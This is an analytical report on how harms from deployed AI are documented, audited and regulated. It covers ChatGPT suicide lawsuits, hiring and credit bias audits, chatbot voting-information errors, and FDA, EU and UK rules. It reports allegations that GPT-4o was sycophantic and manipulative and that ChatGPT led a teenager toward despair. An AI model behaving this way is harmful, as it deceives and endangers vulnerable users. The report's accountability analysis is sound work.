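The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but had chosen not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way. OpenAI replied in November that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help, that he had shown risk factors for years before his death, and that ChatGPT did not cause it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*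 (2025).

If OpenAI's count is right, a system that checked whether each reply mentioned a crisis line would have recorded more than 100 successes, which is uncomfortable for anyone who monitors chatbots. OpenAI came closest to admitting a fault when it said that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, but it did not say that they failed in this one.

OpenAI published plans for better safeguards on the day the Raines sued. By October 2025 it had given ChatGPT users easier access to crisis lines, begun to send sensitive conversations to safer models, and added reminders to take breaks. It also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. The timing suggests the death and the publicity hastened these changes, though OpenAI was already working on some of them.

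In November 2025 lawyers filed seven more lawsuits in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The lawyers claimed that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 cases be coordinated, according to *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (Daily Journal, 2026). By July there were about two dozen cases. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported that lawyers expected at least 50 and that the litigation could last for years.

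The number had reached 33 by 1 December 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, six months after the October update. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law allege that ChatGPT drew him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. If the allegations are true, the improved safeguards also failed.

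A central question in the coordinated cases, still undecided, is whether ChatGPT is a service, as OpenAI argues, or a product with a defective design, as the families argue. If it is a product, the families can rely on stricter rules that don't require them to prove carelessness. In a separate federal case over a murder-suicide, a judge refused to pause the claims while a similar state case continued, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. That ruling was procedural and did not address fault.

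State governments have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026 and followed by eight more states on 14 October. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). These suits may reveal more about assurance than the private ones because they depend on what OpenAI knew when it called ChatGPT safe. Internal test results and monitoring data could become public if the cases reach trial.

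### What reported cases leave out

A well-documented case proves that a failure can happen, and sometimes shows how, but it can't show how often. Dividing 33 lawsuits by ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would not give a rate of harm, because the claims are unproven and most people who are harmed never sue. A yearly increase in cases may mean that the product became more dangerous, that more people used it, or that lawyers began to advertise for clients.

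The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. Deaths of teenagers and unusual poisonings make the news, but a chatbot's failure to suggest a cancer check usually doesn't, because the patient and doctor may never connect the late diagnosis with the conversation. Omissions made up most of the severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark, so public cases probably underrepresent the most common kind of serious error.

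Incident databases also have this problem. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, relies on submissions that mostly link to news stories, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor finds news stories automatically. Both can help compile a list of hazards. For example, a health service could search them for failures of symptom checkers before it writes its own safety case. But many entries lack the model version, the full conversation and any confirmation of what happened.

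Researchers can sometimes estimate how many incidents are missing from two databases. If one contains 60 incidents, the other contains 40, and 20 appear in both, the second database contains a third of the first one's incidents. If it also contains a third of all incidents, the total is 40 × 3 = 120, of which 80 are known. The calculation assumes that appearing in one database makes an incident no more likely to appear in the other. When both databases draw on the news, they share more incidents than they would by chance, so the estimate is too low. The estimate also leaves out incidents that no journalist could have heard of.

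US manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their medical devices may have caused. But the reporting system was designed for broken pumps and failed implants, and it can miss errors made by AI. When software gives a wrong recommendation but otherwise works, there is no broken part to send back, and staff may record the error as a human mistake. In a 2024 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Handley and colleagues examined 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged 108 to be potentially related to the AI, and another 148 contained too little information to tell.

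General chat assistants mostly fall outside device reporting. The doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning had no equivalent official channel for reporting ChatGPT's possible role. Other hospitals learned of it because the doctors wrote up the case for a journal.

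## Independent validation and audits of business and public-information tools

Most evidence about systems in use comes from the companies that run them or from people who say the systems harmed them. In an audit, someone who did not build the system examines it against stated criteria. Banks do something similar with their own models and call it validation.

What an auditor can find depends heavily on who commissioned the work and what access came with it:

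| Who starts the audit | Usual access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation that uses the tool | Its own records, plus whatever the supplier agrees to share | It pays the auditor |
| The supplier | Code, data and staff, usually in confidence | It chooses the questions and may decide what to publish |
| A regulator | Any records it can legally demand | It has few staff and many companies to cover |
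| Researchers or journalists | Answers to inputs they send in themselves | They can't see real decisions |

Researchers can test a résumé-ranking tool with pairs of invented résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. If the scores differ consistently, the name must be the cause, but the researchers can't tell how many real people lost an interview. An auditor with the employer's records can count the rejected applicants in each group. Those records alone won't show whether the tool reacted to names, work history or something else.

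### Model validation in banks

US banks have the longest tradition of independent checks on decision software. From 2011 they followed SR 11-7, guidance that regulators replaced in April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text keeps three main parts of validation. Validators review a model's conceptual soundness, meaning its design, assumptions and data. In outcomes analysis, they compare the model's predictions with what happened. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change.

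Outcomes analysis of a loan model compares predicted defaults with actual ones. If the model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default, the bank expects 200 defaults, and chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 30. If 260 borrowers default, the validators have to find out whether something is wrong with the model or the economy has changed.

The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get the model changed. These experts are often bank employees who had no part in building the model, so they are independent of its developers but not of the bank.

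In some ways the new guidance is weaker than the old. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, while the new guidance leaves the timing to the bank. The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for failing to follow it, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

The guidance also excludes generative AI, including LLMs, on the grounds that the technology is new and changing fast. Banks have to work out suitable controls for themselves. Leung (2026), in *OCC, Fed, and FDIC Just Replaced SR 11-7*, reports that the regulators will issue a separate request for information on AI. Until the regulators issue further guidance, banks have more detailed federal guidance on checking an ordinary credit score than on checking a chat assistant that explains loans to customers.

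The three parts are difficult to apply to LLMs. A validator can ask why a credit model gives income a certain weight, but no comparable design choice explains an LLM's answer about late fees, and the supplier may not disclose the training data. Outcomes analysis is difficult because a reply to "can I skip a payment?" can't be checked against a default or repayment, as a credit model's prediction can. Unannounced updates also complicate monitoring.

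How well the validation guidance fits an LLM depends more on the task than on the technology. If a bank uses an LLM to copy income figures from payslips, validators can check 1,000 of those figures against the payslips and count the errors. This is ordinary outcome testing, and a bank has no good reason to skip it just because the guidance doesn't mention LLMs.

### Impact ratios

Audits of hiring tools usually rest on one number. The impact ratio is the selection rate for one group divided by the selection rate for the group that the tool selects most often. Suppose a tool screens 700 applicants for a job:

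| Group | Applied | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 300 | 66 | 22% | 0.73 |

Under the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Here the tool would have to advance six more women to reach 0.80. The rule is only a rough screen. An employer can defend a low ratio by showing that its criteria are job-related, and a ratio above 0.80 does not rule out discrimination.

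The ratio can change sharply when groups are small. If 6 of 20 men and 2 of 10 women advance, the ratio is 0.67, and one more woman advancing would raise it to 1.00. Auditors should therefore also check whether a gap could be due to chance. In the larger example, a gap that big would arise only about 2% of the time if men and women had equal chances of advancing.

The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks suitable people. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interview app entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for competence in English. If the app gave every group equally meaningless scores, its impact ratio would still be perfect.

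### New York's audit law

New York City has required independent audits of certain automated hiring and promotion tools since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses one of these tools must have an independent auditor calculate its impact ratios every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the audits cover only race and gender, not age or disability.

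For that study, 155 student investigators looked up 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers a tool only if it largely replaces or outweighs human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer that hasn't published an audit may have no such tool, may think its tool is exempt, or may be breaking the law, and outsiders can't tell which.

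Auditors had trouble with the law too. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law. They concluded that it had failed to create an effective system of audits, partly because it didn't clearly define the tools it covers or what makes an auditor independent.

The state comptroller then audited the city agency that enforces the law. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the agency had found one. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the agency's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but they matter little if violations go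 undetected. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

The law has produced some published ratios and a lot of information about why audit laws fail, but no good evidence on whether hiring in New York became fairer.

### Mobley v. Workday

New York's audits do not cover age, which is central to the best-known lawsuit over hiring software. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a supplier of personnel software, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

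Workday's first defence was that employers make the hiring decisions. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court agreed Workday was not an employment agency, but accepted that it could be an "agent" of employers who had handed it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. This is probably the most important ruling so far for suppliers, because it means they may not be able to leave all responsibility with their customers.

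In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to pursue the age claim together. Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the bar for this step is low. Workday had told the court that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system during the relevant period. Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025) cites this figure to show how large the case could become. The figure includes rejections made by people using Workday's software, so it doesn't show how many applications AI rejected.

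More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to split it into individual cases and to refuse wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that the case concerns three features, which two different companies built and trained on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined. The hearing on splitting up the age claim is set for 9 March 2027, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate. Lawyers at Duane Morris explain that a June 2026 ruling on Workday's attempt to have claims dismissed did not settle the merits.

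Workday's argument about configuration also counts against using one impact ratio for the whole product, since that ratio is nearly useless if every customer's set-up is different. One employer could advance 20% of women and 40% of men, a second of the same size could do the reverse, and their combined ratio would be 1.00. This can happen in practice because New York lets employers rely on combined data from several users of a tool in some circumstances.

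### Résumés with the names changed

Researchers can test for bias without any employer's records by randomising the names on résumés, a method economists used on human recruiters long before LLMs. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang, Lin and Tai asked five models to score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with randomly assigned names that suggested the applicant's sex and race. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B.

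The models generally gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower scores. If an employer interviewed everyone above a certain score, these differences would change a candidate's chance of an interview by about one to three percentage points.

An impact-ratio audit would miss a bias of this size. If 30% of one group pass and 28% of an equally qualified group pass, the ratio is 0.93, well above the four-fifths threshold. Yet among a million applicants from the second group, 20,000 would miss out on an interview because of the bias. The four-fifths rule dates from a time when each employer's test affected only its own applicants, and it seems too loose for a model that many employers share.

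Wilson and Caliskan (2024) got much more dramatic results in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They matched 554 résumés with 571 job descriptions using three models based on Mistral 7B, which turn text into numbers and rank résumés by similarity to the job. White-associated names had the advantage in 85.1% of their statistical tests and female-associated names in only 11.1%. The advantage in each test may have been small, and the first figure is not the share of jobs that would go to white applicants, though people often read it that way.

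The two studies' results for women also differ. Different models, prompts and scoring methods can reverse the direction of a bias, so an employer can't rely on a favourable study of a different set-up. All of these models are old by December 2026, and neither study tested a commercial hiring product on real applicants. An employer can repeat the name-swapping test on its own system in a day or two.

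### The Apple Card investigation

Credit decisions are harder for outsiders to test, because they can't easily send a bank thousands of made-up applications. A regulator can demand the real applications. New York's Department of Financial Services did this after November 2019, when the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained that Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit even though they filed joint tax returns.

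The department's *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) covers the automated lending decisions of Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card. Investigators analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York State, reviewed the bank's policies and investigated individual complaints. They found no unlawful discrimination, because men and women with similar credit characteristics had similar outcomes. Couples often share money but have separate credit histories, and the bank assessed each applicant separately. Someone who mainly uses a spouse's card may have a thin credit history.

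The finding is convincing on the question the department asked, but it doesn't show that men and women were equally likely to get a high limit. The comparison holds credit history constant, and credit history may reflect which spouse's name was on the mortgage. The department also criticised the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency. A clear explanation to Hansson's wife on the first day might have prevented much of the dispute.

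### Chatbots and voting rules

Questions about how to vote suit outside audits well, because official answers exist and anyone can ask a chatbot. Errors can also be unusually hard to remedy. A tribunal could order Air Canada to compensate a passenger for its chatbot's mistake, but a voter who misses an election because of a chatbot's error cannot vote in it afterwards.

Before the November 2026 midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on voting logistics. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reports that 14% of their answers in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If all seven answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%, so few of the products had a rate close to the overall 14%.

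Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer API, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had got similar results on the web version. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) raise the same problem about their own June 2026 test of six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. They reached five of the models through APIs. Across ten states, 29% of the answers to ordinary voting questions in English were incomplete, outdated or wrong. The 12% that were outdated or wrong are the closest match to the nonprofit's 14%.

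| Model | English answers that were accurate and complete |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% |

Muse Spark scored lowest and was the only model that the researchers tested by hand in the public chatbot. They warn that this makes its score hard to compare with the others, but the result does show that testing the real product doesn't guarantee a better score. Accuracy fell for every model when the questions were in Spanish, from 71% to 55% overall. The researchers asked each question only once and chose states for their recent rule changes or disputes, so the results are not national error rates.

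The argument over interfaces dates to at least 2024, when Meta dismissed an election test because it did not mirror normal use, according to PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*. Testers often have little choice but to use APIs. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, used them for some models in its election study because the companies' technical restrictions stopped it from collecting chatbot answers automatically. A company that rejects API results could offer auditors a way to test the public product at scale.

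Testers can also use a paired comparison to check whether the interface affects accuracy. Suppose they put 300 questions to both versions on the same day, and 40 answers are wrong in both, 15 only through the API and four only on the web. The error rates are then 18% for the API and 15% for the web. If the two versions were equally accurate, a split as uneven as 15 to 4 would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Anthropic would be right that the interface matters, but the web version would still have a serious problem, as the testers said. The phrase "comparable results" is too vague to distinguish this case from one with no difference.

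API results matter to people who use products built on the API. If a county election office built an assistant on the API, its voters would get whatever safeguards the county had added.

The scoring rule affects results at least as much as the interface does. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of chatbot answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed when the researchers also counted bias and choice of sources. Someone comparing these studies could easily mistake what were mostly changes in definitions for a large improvement or decline in chatbots between May and October.

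### What audits change, and who pays for them

It is hard to prove that an audit caused an improvement. The States United Democracy Center had found that ChatGPT and Google's AI sent voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. On 20 October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT now included voting information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles it with election officials (OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026)). This addresses the fault, but OpenAI may have planned the change anyway. Still, public tests give a company a specific fault to fix and a date to fix it by.

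Critics worry more about audits that a supplier pays for. In 2021 HireVue, which sells interview software, promoted an audit it had commissioned from a consultancy. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution objected that the audit had covered only the software's assessments for early-career jobs, while the company's publicity made the result sound much broader.

Paid auditors often get access that nobody else does, and a contract can protect their independence. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) describe an audit for which Pymetrics, a hiring company, paid them and gave them its source code, while they kept the right to publish what they found. They confirmed that the company's software tested new models against the four-fifths rule before release. They said that they did not examine whether the company's tests for candidates predicted who would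 do a job well. A narrow audit is still useful when its limits are this clear, but an employer would need other evidence that the tests work.

Good access and open publication don't give an auditor the power to get a model changed. Starting in 2020, the lender Upstart let Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, examine its lending model under an agreement with two advocacy groups. The firm found lower approval rates for Black applicants and looked for an alternative model that would narrow the gap. When the work ended in 2024, the firm and Upstart still disagreed about how much accuracy a lender should have to give up for a fairer model, and the firm could not make Upstart adopt one. Bank validators are less independent than Relman Colfax was, but under the Federal Reserve's guidance they should have enough influence to get a model changed.

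## What evidence the law requires

An auditor may be unable to get a fault fixed, but a regulator can sometimes keep a product off the market. The developer's stated purpose for the product largely determines whether the regulator has that power and what evidence the developer must provide. One product may therefore need official permission while another built on the same LLM does not.

| Kind of system | Before release | After release |
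|---|---|---|
| US tool for clinicians, outside device rules | The maker shows clinicians the basis for the advice | No duty to report injuries to the FDA as device incidents |
| US medical device | The maker needs the FDA's permission, unless the risk is low | The maker reports deaths and serious injuries to the FDA |
| EU hiring or credit tool, from December 2027 | The maker assesses its own compliance | The maker monitors the tool and reports serious incidents to national authorities |
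| EU medical software | An approved outside body usually checks the clinical evidence | The maker monitors the product and reports serious incidents |
| UK device in the lowest risk class | The maker declares compliance and registers the product | The maker reports serious incidents to the regulator |
| General chat assistant | Usually no proof that its health or money advice is safe | Some US states have rules for companion chatbots |

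### Four tests for clinical tools in the US

Under the 2016 act mentioned in the first section, clinical decision support software is not a medical device if it passes four tests. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) explains how the FDA applies them. The table uses two of the agency's examples. One tool gives a doctor a list of approved treatments for a patient with asthma, and the other raises an alarm when a patient's records suggest sepsis.

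| Test | Asthma treatment list | Sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or laboratory instruments | Passes | Passes |
| Works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines | Passes | Passes |
| Supports a clinician's decision without directing it | Passes, because it offers options | Fails, because it gives a specific diagnosis |
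| Lets the clinician review the basis for the advice independently | Passes if it explains that basis | Fails, because the decision is urgent |

The sepsis alarm is therefore a device. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted a similar alert, the Epic sepsis model, before the FDA first finalised its guidance in 2022.

Small changes in a tool's inputs or outputs can determine whether device rules apply. Software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack can be exempt, but software that predicts one within the next 24 hours can't. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, while a stream of readings from a continuous monitor counts as a pattern.

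For software to pass the review test, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how it works, what data it relies on and how it performed in validation studies. Describing the data is awkward for a company that builds on someone else's LLM, because it may not know what data the model was trained on. The software should also point out missing or unexpected patient data. The developer gives this evidence to the clinician and decides for itself whether the tool passes. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the guidance, shows that developers may use other approaches as long as the clinician can still review the basis for the advice.

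### What the FDA changed in January 2026

Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave one recommendation instead of a list failed the test about directing a decision. The FDA still takes that view of the law, but no longer intends to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests. For example, a tool may now recommend a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA calls this policy enforcement discretion and could withdraw it without a new act of Congress.

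The guidance gives examples of what is "clinically appropriate" but doesn't define the term. In practice the developer first judges what is clinically appropriate, and a tool that misses a good alternative will also present only one option.

The FDA also moved urgency from the test about directing a decision to the review test, reasoning that automation bias gets worse when a clinician has no time to consider other information. That is plausible, but having time is not enough to protect clinicians from bad advice. Doctors in the Pakistani trial had about 12 minutes per case and flawed advice still misled them, and in the CORA experiment plausible sources made wrong answers more convincing. A tool could therefore follow all of the FDA's recommendations and still mislead its users. The FDA says some developers may need to run usability tests, but it doesn't ask them to plant errors and count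 how many clinicians notice.

Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the current chair of the Senate health committee, had argued that it went beyond the statute and held back innovation, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA commissioner said the revision would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the agency, unusually, did not ask for public comment before issuing the revision.

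The next day the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports. The decision support guidance that the FDA reissued on 29 January still lists the withdrawn document as an existing policy.

### Clearance and planned changes

Makers of moderate-risk devices usually seek clearance by showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through the De Novo route, and high-risk devices need premarket approval. Clearance often doesn't require a trial with patients, so the maker of a cleared AI tool may have shown only that it performs well on stored records or images.

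A maker normally has to return to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan avoids this for changes agreed in advance. It describes the changes, the tests each new version must pass, and the risks. The maker of our symptom assistant might agree that it can retrain the model on new patient messages if the new version still recognises at least 98% of test emergencies and sends no more people to hospital needlessly than before. The FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

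These plans suit changes that the device maker controls. If the assistant runs on another company's LLM, that company may update the model for reasons unrelated to health. In August 2026 the FDA asked for ideas on how device makers could detect and respond to such updates, for instance through contracts or technical controls. It also suggested that model developers could voluntarily file information with the agency about their models. The device maker would still have to evaluate the finished product.

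### Generative AI and mental health

MedTech Dive reported that by September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of which used generative AI. The agency's August paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is a request for comments and sets no evidence requirements. In it, the FDA proposes to judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Covington points out that the paper doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk would require, or which generative AI functions count as devices.

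The paper also suggests assessing generative AI somewhat as regulators assess doctors, with exams, supervision and public reporting, because nobody can test every possible input and output. Exams are probably the weakest part of this proposal, because in the experiment by Bean and colleagues, the models' scores on exam questions did not predict how well members of the public did when using the models. Supervision and reporting would have to make up for this weakness.

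The FDA has not authorised any generative AI tool for mental health. Experts at a November 2025 FDA advisory meeting called for a distinction between products sold directly to the public and prescription devices with clinical oversight, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee*. In September 2026, the FDA's list of guidance in preparation included a document on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices.

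In a pilot called TEMPO, manufacturers can ask the FDA not to enforce requirements such as premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. An AI therapist could therefore treat patients with the FDA's consent before the agency has said what evidence such a product needs.

### Duties and dates in the European Union

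The EU's AI Act covers many kinds of product. Its high-risk category includes tools that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness, price life and health insurance, or triage emergency patients. Their makers have four duties that matter most here:

- Risk management: identify foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, reduce them, and keep the analysis up to date.
- Testing: test the system before release against measures and thresholds chosen in advance.
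- Human oversight: design the system so that a person can understand its limits, override it and stop it.
- Monitoring: collect evidence on performance after sale, and report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days.

This is close to what a good safety case contains, but the Act sets no maximum failure rate. Makers of hiring and credit tools also assess their own compliance, with no outside body involved. The oversight duty requires only that reviewers be able to remain aware of automation bias. A maker could satisfy that with training and a warning, neither of which shows that reviewers catch errors.

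Some tools used for these purposes are not classed as high-risk because they only perform a narrow procedural task. Software that copies income figures from payslips into a form would probably be exempt, although a misread figure can still lead a lender to refuse someone a loan.

None of these duties applies yet. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready and compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives 27 July 2026 as the date the amendments took effect, only days before the duties for hiring and credit tools would have begun. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out the new dates:

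| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone tools, such as those for hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Most systems already on sale by these dates will be exempt unless their makers later change the design significantly. The amendments also weakened companies' duty to make sure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Companies now only have to take measures to support that knowledge.

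Under the EU's existing medical device law, software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs a check by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. From August 2028 the software's maker will also have to meet the AI Act's duties. To reduce duplication, EU amendments now allow the European Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements where a product law gives at least equal protection. The amendments gave machinery more relief by leaving its AI mainly to machinery law, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains.

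### Plans in the United Kingdom

The UK medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, is still deciding how to change its rules. Makers of devices in the lowest risk class, Class I, can declare their own compliance. A national commission set up by the MHRA found that many AI products reach the market this way, so the regulator knows little about their risks and benefits, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. Software that only transcribes or summarises consultations for a clinician to review isn't a device under current rules. NHS organisations can still rely on the safety-case standards DCB0129 and DCB0160.

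The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the commission's main proposal to the L-plates on learner drivers' cars. A new model would first get a limited authorisation for use under close supervision, and a fuller one once it has been shown to be safe and to work in practice. The commission also wants continuous monitoring, a public way to look up incidents with a particular device, and stronger enforcement, including fines.

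In the commission's earlier research, 61% of respondents thought current requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient and 65% wanted more surveillance after release. These answers show demand for stricter rules but don't measure how often patients come to harm. Members of the National AI Commission also discussed oversight of AI sold directly to consumers, according to its minutes. The government has not yet published its formal response, so none of the proposals is law.

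### Why most chat assistants fall outside

US law treats software that gives patients medical recommendations as a device, yet MedTech Dive describes commercial chatbots as outside what the FDA currently regulates. The main reason is intended use. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* explains that a product's labelling, marketing claims and functions can all bring it under FDA oversight. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. ChatGPT nevertheless answers people who ask whether they need a doctor.

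The law has a similar gap for financial advice. Lending laws apply to lenders, and rules on financial advice mostly apply to firms that offer it as a business. Under the AI Act, a bank's tool for assessing whether someone can repay a loan is high-risk, but a general assistant that tells the same person to take out the loan usually isn't. The Act has separate duties for developers of the most powerful general models, but those duties cover large-scale dangers rather than whether a model recognises an asthma attack.

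Some US states have begun to regulate companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Since November 2025, New York has required operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services, and remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. Since January 2026, California has required operators to publish their procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts and to give extra protection to users they know are minors. Anyone harmed by a violation of California's law can sue. California defines companion chatbots broadly enough that the law may also cover general assistants.

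From July 2027, operators in California must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. This will provide some public data, but a high number could mean good detection, many users in distress, or many false alarms. The number also wouldn't show whether the referrals helped, as the case of Adam Raine suggests.

Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots comes closer to requiring proof. It gives suppliers a defence against certain legal claims if they file with the state a policy that includes testing before release and regularly afterwards. The tests should ensure that the chatbot is no riskier than therapy with a licensed professional. The Therabot trial could not have met this standard because it compared the chatbot with a waiting list rather than with therapy.

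### Should proof come before release?

The FDA received more than 500 comments on its August paper, with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, supports risk-based rules in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but warns that badly judged rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

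Some evidence suggests that developers avoid regulated uses. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises on FDA rules, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" and that many companies are focusing on administrative work until the agency clarifies what it wants. This suggests that unclear rules deter companies, which is a different problem from strict rules.

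The Chinese stroke trial better illustrates how delay can harm patients. The difference it found amounts to about 1,000 fewer strokes, heart attacks and related deaths per 100,000 patients within three months. The results appeared about five years after the trial began, so hospitals that waited for proof may have missed several years of benefit. But without the trial, they would have had no good way to tell whether the tool worked.

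People who want proof before release can point to faults that outside researchers found only afterward, such as the cases Epic's first sepsis model missed and the missing crisis banner in ChatGPT Health. Researchers found the first fault using existing records and the second by typing messages for a few days, so neither check needed a five-year trial. Requiring such checks before release probably would not have delayed either product much.

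Whether to wait for more expensive evidence depends on how quickly someone would notice a fault after release. Suppose a new tool would prevent 500 serious harms a year if it is good and cause 1,500 if it is flawed. Waiting a year for a trial means failing to prevent 500 harms if the tool is good and avoiding 1,500 if it is flawed, so on average waiting is better if the chance of a flaw is above 25%. If monitoring would reveal the flaw within a month and the maker then withdrew the tool, releasing a flawed tool early would cause only 125 harms, and waiting would be better only if the chance of a flaw were above 80%.

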